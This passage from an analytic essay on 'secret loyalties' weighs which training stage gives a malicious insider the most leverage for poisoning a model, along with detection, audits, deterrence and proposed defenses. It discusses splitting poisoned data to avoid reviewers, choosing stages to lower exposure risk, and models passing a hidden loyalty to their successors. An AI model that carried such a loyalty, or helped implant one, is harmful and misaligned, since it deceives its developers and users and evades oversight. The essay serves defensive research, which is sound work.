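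The main exception is Banerjee's low rating for automatically checked tasks, which now looks defensible only for loyalties.

### Pretraining as preparation

Even if poisoned pretraining data can't produce a loyalty by itself, it might make one easier to add later. The documents could teach the base model who the principal is, what the principal wants and how a loyal agent behaves. An insider could then use fewer and less explicit post-training examples. It may also take less poisoned data to change a model's knowledge than its behavior.

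Preparation might matter for the language school, because a base model may know nothing about one small school. Without preparation, an employee would have to explain the school in the SFT data, where a colleague might ask why it was there. Preparation would add much less for a government or a famous executive, since they already appear in a huge number of ordinary documents.

There is some evidence that knowledge from pretraining can turn into behavior. Some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents only stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, and the finished agent acted on it. Doing so takes less inference than working out how to help a principal in an unfamiliar situation. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents about badly behaved AI systems had little effect on how the models acted, which is less encouraging for an attacker.

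No published experiment appears to test the preparation hypothesis directly. A researcher could train two base models, one with the preparatory documents and one without, and count how many poisoned SFT examples it takes to instill the loyalty in each. Reviewers could then check whether the examples that worked on the prepared model looked less suspicious than those that worked on the other.

If the hypothesis is right, the same documents could also make a company's safety monitors easier to compromise, because developers often build these monitors by fine-tuning the base model they use for their products. This is more speculative, since it is unclear how much of what the base model learned would remain usable after fine-tuning.

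Someone could also split poisoned data between stages so that each part looks harmless to its reviewers. Sanderson and colleagues showed that two small changes to post-training data could succeed together when one of them failed alone. Nobody seems to have tested splitting poisoned data between pretraining and post-training.

An insider who divides the poison between two datasets would need access to both, or an accomplice. Such access may be common in a small team, as K2-Horizon's overlapping contributor lists suggest. Two edits also give colleagues two chances to notice something, so dividing the poison helps only if it makes each part much harder to recognize.

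### Changing one assumption at a time

The ranking at the start of this section assumes an engineer with a fixed trigger in mind, a single release, and a company that keeps no tamper-proof record of its training data. For that engineer, the final checkpoint gives the most leverage, followed by post-training data, then mid-training and pretraining. The order within post-training is uncertain because an SFT backdoor needs the fewest poisoned examples, but later preference tuning and reinforcement learning may remove it.

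If the engineer wants a broad loyalty instead, replacing the whole model still gives the most leverage, because the engineer can train the substitute at length. Editing a few neurons no longer works, since it can add only a fixed output. Pretraining falls further behind because researchers have implanted only simple triggered behaviors at that stage.

The written principles that a grading model applies become a more attractive target because their purpose is to shape behavior in general. Kwon (2026) notes in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that someone who changed them might not need much poisoned data. This is consistent with Banerjee's high rating for AI feedback.

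How far SFT falls depends on how much data a loyalty needs. Kwon expected a loyalty to need substantially more data than a backdoor. A commenter on the post strongly disagreed, arguing that a frontier model has already learned what a well-known organization wants and how a secret supporter would act. A one-sentence prompt could get the model to act as that supporter, so a small amount of training should be able to make it do so in response to a cue.

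Kwon accepted that the model has the knowledge but replied that playing a character is different from pursuing someone's interests strategically across many situations. The one direct comparison supports Kwon's view, since Lamerton and Roger needed far more examples to train a loyalty than to train a simple backdoor. But the loyalty training had to overcome the model's reluctance to encourage violence, so training a model to favor one language school might take far fewer examples.

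If the commenter is right, preparation in pretraining would also be unnecessary for any well-known principal.

For an engineer, the stage with the most leverage is largely whichever one they have permission to change, and an annotator may be limited to preference data. An executive may be able to influence the choice of checkpoint, approve an exception to a security rule or order a change to the written principles. The final checkpoint and the principles therefore rank higher for an executive than for an engineer, while editing a dataset by hand ranks lower because the executive would probably need help.

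Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk, especially once AI systems loyal to them have replaced their employees. A chief executive could then tell the AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and no other human would need to know. Every stage would give the executive about the same leverage, because the AI workforce would have access to all of them.

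A company's records affect which stage gives an insider the most leverage. If the company reliably prevents replacement but doesn't track its data, the insider has to turn to data poisoning. Davidson thinks loyalties could plausibly succeed in that case, and expects this protection to be inadequate in the long run.

If the company also records everything the model trains on, an insider needs data that looks harmless even to someone investigating later. Davidson suggests that researchers studying this case start with a password that removes a model's safeguards, since that is the easiest dangerous behavior to implant. He also recommends extra caution with data generated while the model is still in training, which would mostly apply to the later stages.

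Kwon is relatively optimistic about detecting loyalties when defenders can inspect all the data, because a loyalty should leave more data for them to find. But the poisoned examples in Phantom Transfer survived aggressive filtering. Directly questioning the finished model caught some of what the data checks missed, though it worked less well when the implanted behavior had a trigger.

Good records probably help most in exposing SFT tampering. An investigator who suspects an SFT edit can search a few million examples and trace each one to its source. Records would help less with pretraining, because 250 poisoned documents are hard to find among billions even with a complete history.

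Several releases favor the early stages. Suppose every act of tampering has a 10 percent chance of exposure. Someone who replaced the checkpoint in each of five releases would have a chance of exposure of

1 − 0.9^5

or about 41 percent. An edit to data that all five releases use carries the initial 10 percent risk only once, although the file stays in storage where somebody may find it later. The edit also has to survive training each time. Pretraining data and reusable post-training datasets therefore become more valuable, and the final checkpoint loses much of its lead.

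If a model could pass its loyalty to its successor, the insider would not need to instill it again. Kwon argues that this would also give defenders something specific to monitor. A loyal model could help its principal in many ways, but to influence a successor it has to interact with the development process, which the company can monitor.

### Is the threat overrated?

One reason to think so is that a loyalty may not yet be worth implanting. Banerjee wrote in 2025 that an attacker would gain nothing valuable from a loyalty in Claude Opus 4, because the model wasn't intelligent enough to use it well. Davidson likewise said in January 2026 that these attacks could be truly catastrophic only with much more capable AI. Both expected this to change. But the argument doesn't apply to simpler implants, since a coding model that introduces a vulnerability on cue could already be useful to a spy.

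A second reason is that people can be deterred. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (2026), a post comparing deliberate loyalties with other reasons a model might deceive its developers, notes that an insider has a career, a reputation and freedom to lose. A training process that produces a harmful goal by accident has nothing to lose. If an insider has a chance *p* of gaining a benefit *B*, and a chance *c* of suffering a loss *L*, the attempt looks worthwhile only when

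p × B > c × L

If an insider has a 10 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of punishment, the benefit has to be worth more than five times the loss to justify the attempt. This should deter most employees, but it may not deter an executive who expects to control a very powerful system, or a spy whose government will protect them.

Deterrence also requires someone to identify the culprit. A deliberate act has to go through data, code or weights that the company controls, so it may leave evidence. The post cites an exercise in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. But if models sometimes favor their creators without anyone intending it, a loyalty to an employee might justify investigating the model but not the employee, which could protect a guilty employee. A loyalty that seemed designed to avoid detection would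 be more incriminating.

The insider also has to know whether the implant worked. For the Welsh switch, a few prompts would be enough. A loyalty is much harder to test because it has to work in situations the insider hasn't thought of. Roughly 300 varied tests without a failure would make the insider about 95 percent confident that the loyalty fails in fewer than 1 in 100 relevant situations, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Tests on company systems could leave a record. Another advantage of the later stages is that the insider can test a nearly finished model.

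The post suggests that many attackers might accept a 90 percent risk of losing control to the AI in return for a 10 percent chance of a loyal superintelligence. Insiders can also adapt to audits they know about, unlike accidental faults.

In May 2026 Banerjee gave five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals that nobody intended. He argues that the problem is tractable, but he still expects it to become a serious risk within a few years.

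His first reason is that a company can copy the attacker's method on its own models, study the traces it leaves and look for the same traces elsewhere. He also makes what he calls a weak claim, that the loyalty must be detectable to some extent because an attacker will want to check that it is there. But someone who knows the trigger can check with one prompt, while someone who doesn't may have to search an enormous number of possibilities. The detector for neuron edits suggests that copying an attack to learn its traces can work, at least for attacks that closely resemble known ones.

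He also expects attackers to rely on automated AI researchers, so a company could catch them by monitoring the instructions people give those agents. These instructions should be easier to understand than the work of a superhuman AI. However, this monitoring would miss an employee who edited a file by hand. Researchers who study loyalties for legitimate reasons also give agents similar instructions, so somebody would have to sort through the false alarms. At Anthropic, people already read only a tiny share of the agent transcripts that monitors flag.

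The third reason is that one attacker is unlikely to reach every company, so models from different companies could check one another's work. A shared flaw in how companies train models could misalign all the models in similar ways, but it wouldn't make them loyal to the same person. However, cross-checking needs a rival model of similar ability, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead. Cross-checking could also miss a deliberate coding fault that looks like an ordinary mistake.

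Fourth, a company that catches an attacker can dismiss them, have them prosecuted and retrain the model with more confidence. Catching an accidentally misaligned model, by contrast, does not stop the next training run from producing another. Banerjee concedes that catching attackers works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute or remove from a network. A state could also recruit a second employee.

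Finally, the number of people and organizations that an attacker would want a model to serve is limited. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also treats this as an advantage for defenders. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider with relevant access. Auditors could test a model's behavior toward each one. They could also pose as the principal and see whether the model responds differently.

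The shorter list is much more practical. If a test wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent names, an audit of 25 names would produce a false alarm about one time in four, while an audit of 2,000 would produce about 20. Lamerton and Roger have also shown that tests of a model's answers can miss a narrow loyalty. A list of principals would not help auditors find the Welsh switch, which has no principal.
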